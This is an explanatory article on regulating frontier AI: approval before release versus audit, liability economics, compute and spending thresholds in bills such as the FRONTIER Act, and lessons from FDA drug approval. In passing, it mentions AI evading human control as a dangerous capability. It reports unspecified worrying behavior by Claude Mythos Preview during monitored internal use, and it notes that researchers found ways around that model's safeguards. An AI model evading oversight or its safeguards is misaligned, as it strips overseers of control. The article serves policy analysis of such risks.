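# Regulating frontier AI: approval before release, audit after release and international coordination

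## Three ways to regulate frontier AI

Frontier AI regulation is governments' effort to control the most capable AI models and the companies that train them. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can draft a contract, write software or search a bank's network for security flaws.

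Governments have three main ways to regulate frontier AI. They can require *pre-approval*, which forbids a company to release a model until an authority has reviewed the evidence and consented. They can use *audits*, in which an outside party examines the model or the company's practices against a stated standard, usually once the model is in use. Or they can pursue *international coordination*, agreeing on common rules with other governments and checking that everyone follows them.

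In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because a regulator has to decide whom to cover before anyone has tested the finished model. Their examples of danger included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that predicts how toxic a chemical is, and conceded that their definition was too loose to put into law. They judged that no model then in use appeared to have reached that level of danger. By June 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, was describing its newest class of models as having crossed a threshold of significant risk.

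### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model of that class, and its path shows where a government could step in.

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. In the first phase of training, computers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. A second phase, post-training, rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. The total number of arithmetic operations in training is the *training compute*, which regulators use as a rough early sign of how capable the model will be. Training happens on specialized chips, and Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government can track physical goods much more easily than software that anyone can copy. A government could require companies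 to register large training runs, or even to ask permission for them.

The next stage is *internal use*, when the developer's own staff use the model. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The model's system card, in which Anthropic published its test results, describes an assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) before that step. The company allowed 24 hours for the review, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks on a live network had been hard to imitate in a test. A rule that applies only at release takes effect too late to cover internal use.

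In April Anthropic made a *limited release* of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that within about a month the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other code, and that 99 percent of them were still unrepaired, although Anthropic had not yet said how many it had confirmed. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A limited release is a convenient time for outside testing, because the model is finished and few people have it.

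General release followed on June 9, less than three months after the restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with safeguards that block hacking and sensitive questions about biology. On the same day, Anthropic gave the Glasswing group Claude Mythos 5, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. An authority that approves "the model" therefore has to specify whether its approval covers just the weights or the weights with a particular set of safeguards and customers.

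Ball observes that developers change their models' weights almost weekly after release, sometimes with an announcement and sometimes as a quiet repair. Governments can still act at this point if the developer runs the model on its own computers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government issued an export directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens. Such an order would not work for an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, because people would keep the copies they already had.

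### What each approach would do about a hacking model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into company networks for anyone who asks.

Under pre-approval, the developer submits its test results to an authority before release. The authority, or testers it trusts, then runs *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. They might have the model attack a mock network and record how far it gets, then try to persuade it to bypass its safeguards. The authority can refuse, consent, or consent with conditions, such as limiting access to hospitals, banks and software makers for the first three months. Until it decides, neither criminals nor defenders can use the model, so defenders continue to miss flaws it would have found.

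An audit rule lets a developer sell a model before auditors review it. Some months later, the auditors ask for the developer's *safety framework*, its written statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, and compare it with the company's records. They check whether the company ran the hacking tests it promised and how quickly it closed the accounts of customers who were attacking someone. They also learn from incident reports how criminals actually used the model, which laboratory tests can't show. The authority can then order repairs or a withdrawal, but by that time attackers have already broken into some networks.

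Neither approval before release nor audit after release does much about a model from abroad. If one country withholds a model capable of hacking and another releases one, attackers will use the released model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026, and the American agency that assessed it could only report on a model that was already on the internet. To coordinate, governments would need to agree before such a model exists on which tests it must pass, who runs them and how each side can confirm that the other has complied.

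The agency is a small center in the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by October 2026 (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). President Trump had ordered federal agencies that September to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center's tasks include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

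Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government research body. NIST lists joint tests by the institute and its American counterpart, including one before a model's release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It has a binding law to enforce, while the British and American bodies depend largely on developers' cooperation.

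### Rules before harm or lawsuits after it

Approval and audit both impose duties on a company even if it has hurt nobody. Under liability, the older alternative, a company can act as it sees fit, but anyone it injures can sue. Ball describes such lawsuits as the current American default for frontier AI development, because some liability almost certainly applies already.

The classic account of when each method works better is Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two on four factors:

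- who knows more about the risk, the authority or the private parties;
- whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm;
- whether the injurer might never face a suit;
- what each system costs to administer.

The second and third have a simple piece of mathematics behind them, in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends an amount *x* on care. An accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and causes harm *h*. The best level of care, counting everyone's costs, is the one that minimizes

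*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

A company that fears only lawsuits has a different sum to do. Call its assets *y* and the chance that a victim sues *q*. It minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min{*h*, *y*},

where min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a court can't collect money that isn't there. If a suit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the company takes exactly the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little. To put invented figures on it: with a harm of $1 trillion, assets of $100 billion and an even chance of a suit, the company acts as though the harm were $50 billion, a twentieth of the real figure.

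In the model, regulation goes wrong for a different reason, which is that the regulator can't see how much harm each company might do and so sets one standard for all of them. The safer companies then spend too much on care and the riskier ones too little.

**Knowledge.** The developer builds, tests and monitors the model, which favors liability because liability leaves decisions about care to the party that understands the risk. But Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, and Anthropic's staff learned the most worrying facts about Mythos Preview only after they had begun using it. In an extension of Shavell's model, when the regulator knows something the companies don't, a standard can correct for companies that underestimate the danger. CAISSI works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it could plausibly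 know more than the companies about foreign hackers, for example. Ball thinks the companies know more, and that officials defer to them because they can't judge the technology for themselves. On balance, this factor favors neither liability nor regulation by much.

The case for acting before harm is much stronger when it rests on developers' limited **ability to pay**. The American state bills that CSIS compared define a catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer might well be able to pay $1 billion, but it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

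Insurance could increase the sum available to pay for harm, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that where insurers are good at reducing a type of harm, there is a reason to make AI developers more liable for it. The effect on safety depends largely on whether insurers can observe the precautions developers take. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains that an insurer that can observe a client's precautions sets the premium accordingly, which preserves the incentive to take care, while one that can't tends to weaken that incentive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that liability that falls due only in an existential catastrophe is useless, because nobody would be alive to collect. It proposes an earlier trigger, such as deploying an unsafe system without an independent safety certificate. This would be close to requiring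 approval before release, but with a fine instead of a ban.

**Escaping suit.** A company whose network has been robbed can see the intrusion but can seldom tell which model was used. The thief may be overseas, or may have used several models, including one running on a home computer. Shavell identified harm that is hard to trace, or spread thinly over many people, as the kind that doesn't lead to a lawsuit. The textbook remedy is to raise the damages, so that if only one injurer in ten pays, that one pays ten times the harm. But a developer that couldn't pay once can't pay ten times, so inability to pay and escaping suit make each other worse.

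A negligence rule would also require courts to decide how careful a developer must be, since a company pays only if its care fell short of that standard. Ball points out that judges and juries would set the standard case by case, in a system where very few cases reach trial. Shavell's analysis shows that even under a perfect negligence rule, a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to do less of the risky activity. He gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to write into such a standard.

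**Administrative cost.** Liability appears cheaper to administer, because lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to examine harmless models as well as dangerous ones and could not keep up if it reviewed every weekly update. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The cost of regulating frontier AI is also limited by the small number of companies involved. According to CSIS, CAISI's agreements for testing before release covered five developers in mid-2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

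Shavell did not think a government had to choose between liability and a required standard. In his model, using both usually works better than using either alone. The standard can then be lower, because companies that know they are risky will do more than the minimum for fear of being sued. Liability adds nothing only when that fear is very weak, and the government then has to rely on the standard alone. A chatbot that botches a tax return is a case for using both, while an attack on a national power grid is probably a case for the standard alone. The model does not show whether approval or audit is better. Although it requires a company to meet the standard before it may act, as pre-approval would, it has no term for the cost of checking or of waiting while someone checks.

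### Chronology

The dates up to June 2026 largely follow CSIS.

- **2023:** licensing proposals from OpenAI and from Anderljung and colleagues; President Biden's Executive Order 14110; AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom
- **May 2024:** Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- **June 2024:** EU AI Act
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom's veto of California S.B. 1047
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris
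- **June 2025:** US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI
- **July 2025:** America's AI Action Plan
- **September 2025:** California S.B. 53
- **December 2025:** New York RAISE Act; President Trump's order on a national AI policy framework
- **March 2026:** White House legislative recommendations
- **April 2026:** Claude Mythos Preview
- **June 2026:** White House order on voluntary testing before release; Claude Fable 5; export directive on Mythos and Fable
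- **September 2026:** President Trump's "superintelligence" order
- **October 2026:** the name CAISSI in use
- **December 2026:** FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan), MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) and SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), the three proposals in Transformer (December 2026), "The strongest AI bills yet"

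## Which models and developers the rules cover

Before a government can require approval or an audit, it has to decide who must comply. Lawmakers can use five kinds of test: the compute used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the developer's spending on development, the model's measured capability, and an official's decision to name a particular model.

Defining coverage by capability comes closest to addressing what governments are worried about. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) released in July covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health. But a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and guess what other people could modify the model to do. The definition also gives no score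 at which performance becomes high.

Designation by an official is quicker. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for Mythos and Fable by name, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Such a letter makes clear which models it covers. But developers can't plan for it, and an official could single out a company for bad reasons.

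Most frontier AI laws start with training compute, then add a test based on revenue or spending to exempt universities and small companies. Compute is at least a rough sign of what a model can do, and the developer knows the amount approximately in advance because it has to reserve the chips. Revenue and spending are already in a company's accounts, but they don't show what any one model can do.

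### Counting the operations

For a language model, a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict a token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

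Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model trained with about as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, is at more than three times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in American texts. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

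This calculation is for a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and *N* then counts only those. If the model above used 40 billion parameters per token, training it on the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

| Rule and category | Training compute | Money test |
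|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | above 10²⁵ | none |
| California SB 53: large frontier developer | above 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: large frontier developer | above 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026): frontier developer | above 10²⁶ | none |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | above 10²⁶ | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
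| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | above 10²⁶ | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as how many people use it. California places lighter duties on developers that pass its compute threshold but not its revenue threshold.

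The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the House of Representatives. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first among its sponsors. The bill's financial tests are partly a response to an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft largely followed the state laws' definitions but added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". The threshold would have exempted a laboratory with rich investors but no customers, even if it trained a frontier model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

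The July bill closes that loophole only for the lowest tier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, that tier has no revenue floor, but the higher tiers have minimums for both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years and earned $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the models it released, but it would not need a published safety framework or an annual audit. According to the LessWrong post, roughly five companies would be in the top tier.

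The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, this definition might exclude a subsidiary that a company owns outright. This looks like a drafting error, and it would be a serious one if the bill became law.

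Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill on November 19, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have barred states from imposing their own duties in the same areas. They also report that Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill. If the revision kept the July bill's financial thresholds, a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under California law but an ordinary one under federal law.

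### How capability gets past a compute line

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model gives it a web browser, a program for running code and a routine for checking its own work. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews additions of this kind and converts each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning (a short round of further training) typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A fivefold gain would raise the model from 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to the equivalent of 1.8 × 10²⁶, well over the American threshold, but its official count would barely increase. The conversion is rough, since a tool that helps a great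 deal with web research may not help at all with chemistry.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by counting the computation used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as in the original run, so a long second phase of training can push a model over the threshold. It doesn't count tools or the computation a model uses while answering. Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) that, on problems a small model could already sometimes solve, extra computation per answer let it outperform a model 14 times larger. Customers pay for this computation, so an attacker with a large budget may be using a more capable system than the regulator had in mind when it classified the model.

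*Distillation* lets a developer avoid the threshold more completely. The developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large one, and the student picks up some of the larger model's skill. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding 10 billion tokens of a frontier model's answers increases that by only a thousandth, so the student stays below every threshold in the table. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law follows California's definition, which has no such clause.

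Falling costs weaken any fixed threshold, even if nobody is trying to avoid it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent. Those are the costs of running a model, so they don't directly show how fast a limit on training compute goes out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵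 in a little over two years.

An authority could lower the threshold as methods improve, and the European Commission has the power to amend its own. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the American thresholds at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if the rules are meant to cover only the leading models, but thresholds meant to guard against a fixed danger should fall as methods improve, because help with making a biological weapon does as much harm from a cheap model as from an expensive one.

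Rules that take effect at release can miss models that never leave the company. The EU's AI Act attaches its duties to models on the market. Its preamble exempts some purely internal use but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so it is somewhat unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model that its developer never sells. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold, and a large developer must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. But the basic report on a model is due only at deployment, which the bill defines as giving outsiders access for purposes other than developing or evaluating the model. A company in the lowest tier could therefore use a model in its own research for a year without publishing anything about it. The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft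 from December 2026, would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment too, as Hashim and colleagues report.

### Weights, system or application

Even when the rules clearly cover a model, it isn't obvious what the authority should examine. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argue that drug-style approval might fit frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A drug company submits a specific compound, at a specific dose, for a specific disease, and can make the same tablet for decades.

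The rules could treat an AI model's weights, the whole system or an application as the product. The weights are the natural choice for an open-weight model, because users can remove everything else. When a developer runs the model on its own computers, customers use a system that combines the weights with instructions, safeguards and tools. Test results for Claude Fable 5 would be a poor guide to Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. An application might be a program that another company builds on the model to sort patients in an emergency room. Harm is easiest to judge at this level, but there may be thousands of applications, and the model's developer may know little about most of them.

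The authority also has to decide when an update turns a model into a new product. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is close to circular, because the developer may need the assessment to know whether the change was significant. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the bill's rule for counting compute, which treats fine-tuning as a substantial modification even though fine-tuning changes the weights and may not change the deployment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write proper criteria.

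Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This exempts a small business that adapts a model to its own paperwork, but also someone who removes the safeguards, which takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

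An authority could not fully review every weekly update, so it might ask for a short set of automated tests after each one and a full review only if the scores changed. This approach would depend on how well the tests detected important changes in the model.

### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for applying the rules to the largest developers as companies. Coverage then wouldn't depend on the traits of each model, which would avoid many of these puzzles.

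Covering companies based on their AI spending has considerable advantages. A company that spends $10 billion on AI is covered before it releases anything and through every update, whether its models improve through training, tools or longer computation. Much of the risk also depends on how the company behaves, including how well it protects model weights from theft and who supervises a model that is doing the company's own research.

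The case for regulating models rather than companies is that a model can be dangerous outside the company that built it, as when a developer publishes the weights. A test based on company spending would also miss a small firm whose distilled model is good at hacking, yet impose every duty on a large company even if its newest models were harmless. Approval before release requires a specific model to assess, since an authority can hardly approve in advance whatever a company builds next. An audit of a developer's practices doesn't, so it fits well with company-based rules.

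The July FRONTIER Act applies its revenue and spending test only to developers above its compute threshold, so a company that reached a dangerous capability with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be outside the bill however much it had spent. Covering developers that meet either test would fix this. Small developers with dangerous models would still be exempt, and for them the better remedy is probably a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold. A spending test will cover most of the models that matter while only a few very large companies can build the most capable ones, but it will cover fewer as the same abilities become cheaper to reproduce.

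## How approval works for medicines and what it costs

Proposals to approve AI before release are usually modeled on the regulation of medicines. The AI Now Institute traces calls for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines this kind of regulation as a veto combined with compulsory experiments. Many governments require a fee or a form before a business can enter a market, but this doesn't meet Carpenter's definition because it requires no experiment.

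### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the drug to people, it sends the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for human trials. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trials can begin, although the FDA can still halt them later.

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose, typically in 20 to 100 people, many of them healthy volunteers. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, which gives a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 may involve 3,000 patients. The company randomly assigns them to the new drug or to either a placebo or an existing treatment, and where possible neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. Even a trial of this size can miss rare dangers. A side effect that occurs in one patient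 in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing among 3,000 people taking the drug.

Most drugs fail during the trials. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reported that fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became products, compared with about one in three in the 1950s. Companies abandon most of these drugs themselves, so the FDA never has to refuse them. Carpenter points out that the main cost of approval is running the trials, not the decision at the end.

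A company whose drug succeeds in trials submits a new drug application, a large file that covers the trials, the manufacturing and the proposed label. The FDA takes 60 days to check whether the file is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant improvement for a serious condition. These targets go back to a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that fund the reviewers. FDA doctors and statisticians check the company's analysis, often by redoing it from the individual patients' data, while inspectors visit factories and trial sites. The drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target.

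The FDA can approve the drug or send a letter listing problems with the application, which the company can then try to fix. Approval applies to a particular use and dose. It may come with conditions, such as a prominent warning on the label, a rule that only certain hospitals may give the drug, or a requirement to run further trials. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the company can't advertise it for those uses. The FDA continues to collect reports of harm after approval and can take the drug off the market.

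### Who has to prove what

Until 1938 an American company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could prosecute the company only for putting the wrong name on the bottle, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023). The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. But the FDA had 60 days, which it could extend to 180, to block a drug, and if it did nothing the company could sell it.

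Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, describes the main changes. A company now had to prove that its drug was effective for the use it claimed, as well as safe. The FDA gained control over human trials. A drug no longer went on sale automatically when the FDA's deadline passed, so from then on a company could not sell its drug while the FDA was undecided.

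Approval for AI would probably be closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 one. An authority would want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but would have little reason to ask whether it writes good software, since customers can judge that themselves.

Aircraft certification is the other model that AI proposals cite. A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a *type certificate*, which covers the design. Each plane built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which safety regulations apply, add special conditions for features the regulations don't cover, and agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each requirement. The manufacturer then does the calculations, ground tests and test flights, and FAA staff, or company employees acting on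 the FAA's behalf, check the results. For a failure that would destroy the aircraft, the guideline is a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is over 100,000 years, too long to test in flight, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts, which they can do because they know how the parts work together. Researchers have no comparable knowledge of AI models, so an authority would have to rely mainly on experiments, as the FDA does.

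### When it pays to wait for a test

Suppose a product has a probability *p* of being seriously harmful. If it is harmful it causes a loss *H*, and if it is safe it brings a benefit *B*. Refusing the product is worth nothing either way. Approving it immediately is worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*,

which is better than refusal when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose *p* = 2 percent, *H* = 500 and *B* = 20, with the benefit arriving at 1 a month for 20 months. Immediate approval beats refusal because *p* is below the threshold of 20/520, or about 3.8 percent. The expected value of immediate approval is 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 500 = 9.6.

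The authority could instead spend three months testing, which reduces the benefit of a safe product from 20 to 17. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe products. If it catches 90 percent of harmful ones, testing is worth

0.98 × 0.95 × 17 − 0.02 × 0.10 × 500 = 14.8,

so it is well worth the wait. If it catches only 30 percent, the second term grows from 1 to 7 and the total falls to 8.8, which is worse than approving the product without any test. The break-even is a test that catches about 38 percent. Approval is worth no more than the tests behind it, and a weak test can leave people worse off than no test at all.

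The length of the wait matters too. In this example, even the test that catches 90 percent is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about eight and a half months. A 12-month review, roughly the FDA's target for an ordinary new drug, would reduce the value to 6.4. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) similarly objects that AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes about 10 to 15 years to develop.

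A good test is worth even more when the danger is greater. If *p* were 10 percent, immediate approval would be worth −32, so the authority would refuse. It would still refuse with the weak test, since approving whatever passed would be worth about −20. With the strong test, approving whatever passed would be worth 9.5, so people would get a product they would otherwise have gone without.

These figures are based on the assumptions that a harmful product has no benefits, that testing has no drawback except delay, and that a company whose safe product fails the test can't try again. Another assumption is that a newer product replaces this one on a fixed date, so testing shortens the time it is on sale. The most questionable assumption is that delay doesn't reduce the harm, so a dangerous product causes a loss of 500 whether it goes on sale today or in three months. If hospitals and banks could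 use those three months to repair their software, waiting would be worth more than in this example.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

Peltzman's study is still the best-known estimate of how much drug approval reduces the number of new drugs. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market and the number of drugs companies had already developed. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year. Companies introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the 1962 amendments.

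The decline mattered only if the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug once they had some experience of it, so he compared the sales of new drugs one year and four years after their introduction. The drugs introduced just before the amendments kept their share of prescriptions, which suggested that few had been useless. He estimated that the benefits patients lost far exceeded the money they saved on bad drugs, for a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, similar to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

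Peltzman also checked this against expert opinion, which gave less clear evidence. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The proportion had halved, but the difference could have been due to chance. He calculated that the money wasted on doubtful drugs had fallen only about as much as the benefit from new drugs in general.

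Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman had attributed everything his model couldn't explain to regulation. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries. To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science and were also affected by the thalidomide scare, but did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that American regulation raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise.

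That is more convincing than Peltzman's figure because it has a comparison group. But Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the comparison may understate the effect of the American rules. The British data also included only two years before the change. The amendments likely made new drugs considerably more expensive to develop, but they probably didn't cause the whole decline.

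Neither result shows whether patients were worse off overall. Peltzman's article left out the effects on drug safety, which he covered in a longer study. He also measured the value of drugs by what people paid for them. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Gieringer (1985), otherwise a critic of the FDA, thought spending was a poor measure of health benefits because worthless patent medicines had often sold very well. These figures are also a poor guide to what a safety review of AI would cost, because much of the cost came from having to prove effectiveness.

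### Deaths from delay

The effects of delay are more relevant to AI. Grabowski and colleagues found that the FDA's average time to approve a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Critics called this a *drug lag*, because patients in other countries often got new medicines first.

Gieringer tried to estimate how many deaths were caused by delays in approving drugs. He took the decline in American death rates from diseases such as stroke, high blood pressure and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of it was due to drugs. He then assumed that a delay in approval would postpone all of that benefit equally. On this basis, he calculated that a one-year delay caused 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. As he acknowledged, the method could overstate the number, since doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure for years after the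 FDA approved them. It also left out drugs that companies never developed because of the rules, and people who survived with disabilities.

Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, are the critics' favorite example. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks, seven months after a published trial showed that it saved lives. The FDA estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year, which implies roughly 4,000 to 5,800 avoidable deaths during those seven months. Gieringer estimated a much higher total of 45,000 to 70,000 because he counted from 1974, when there was already some evidence that beta blockers worked for this purpose.

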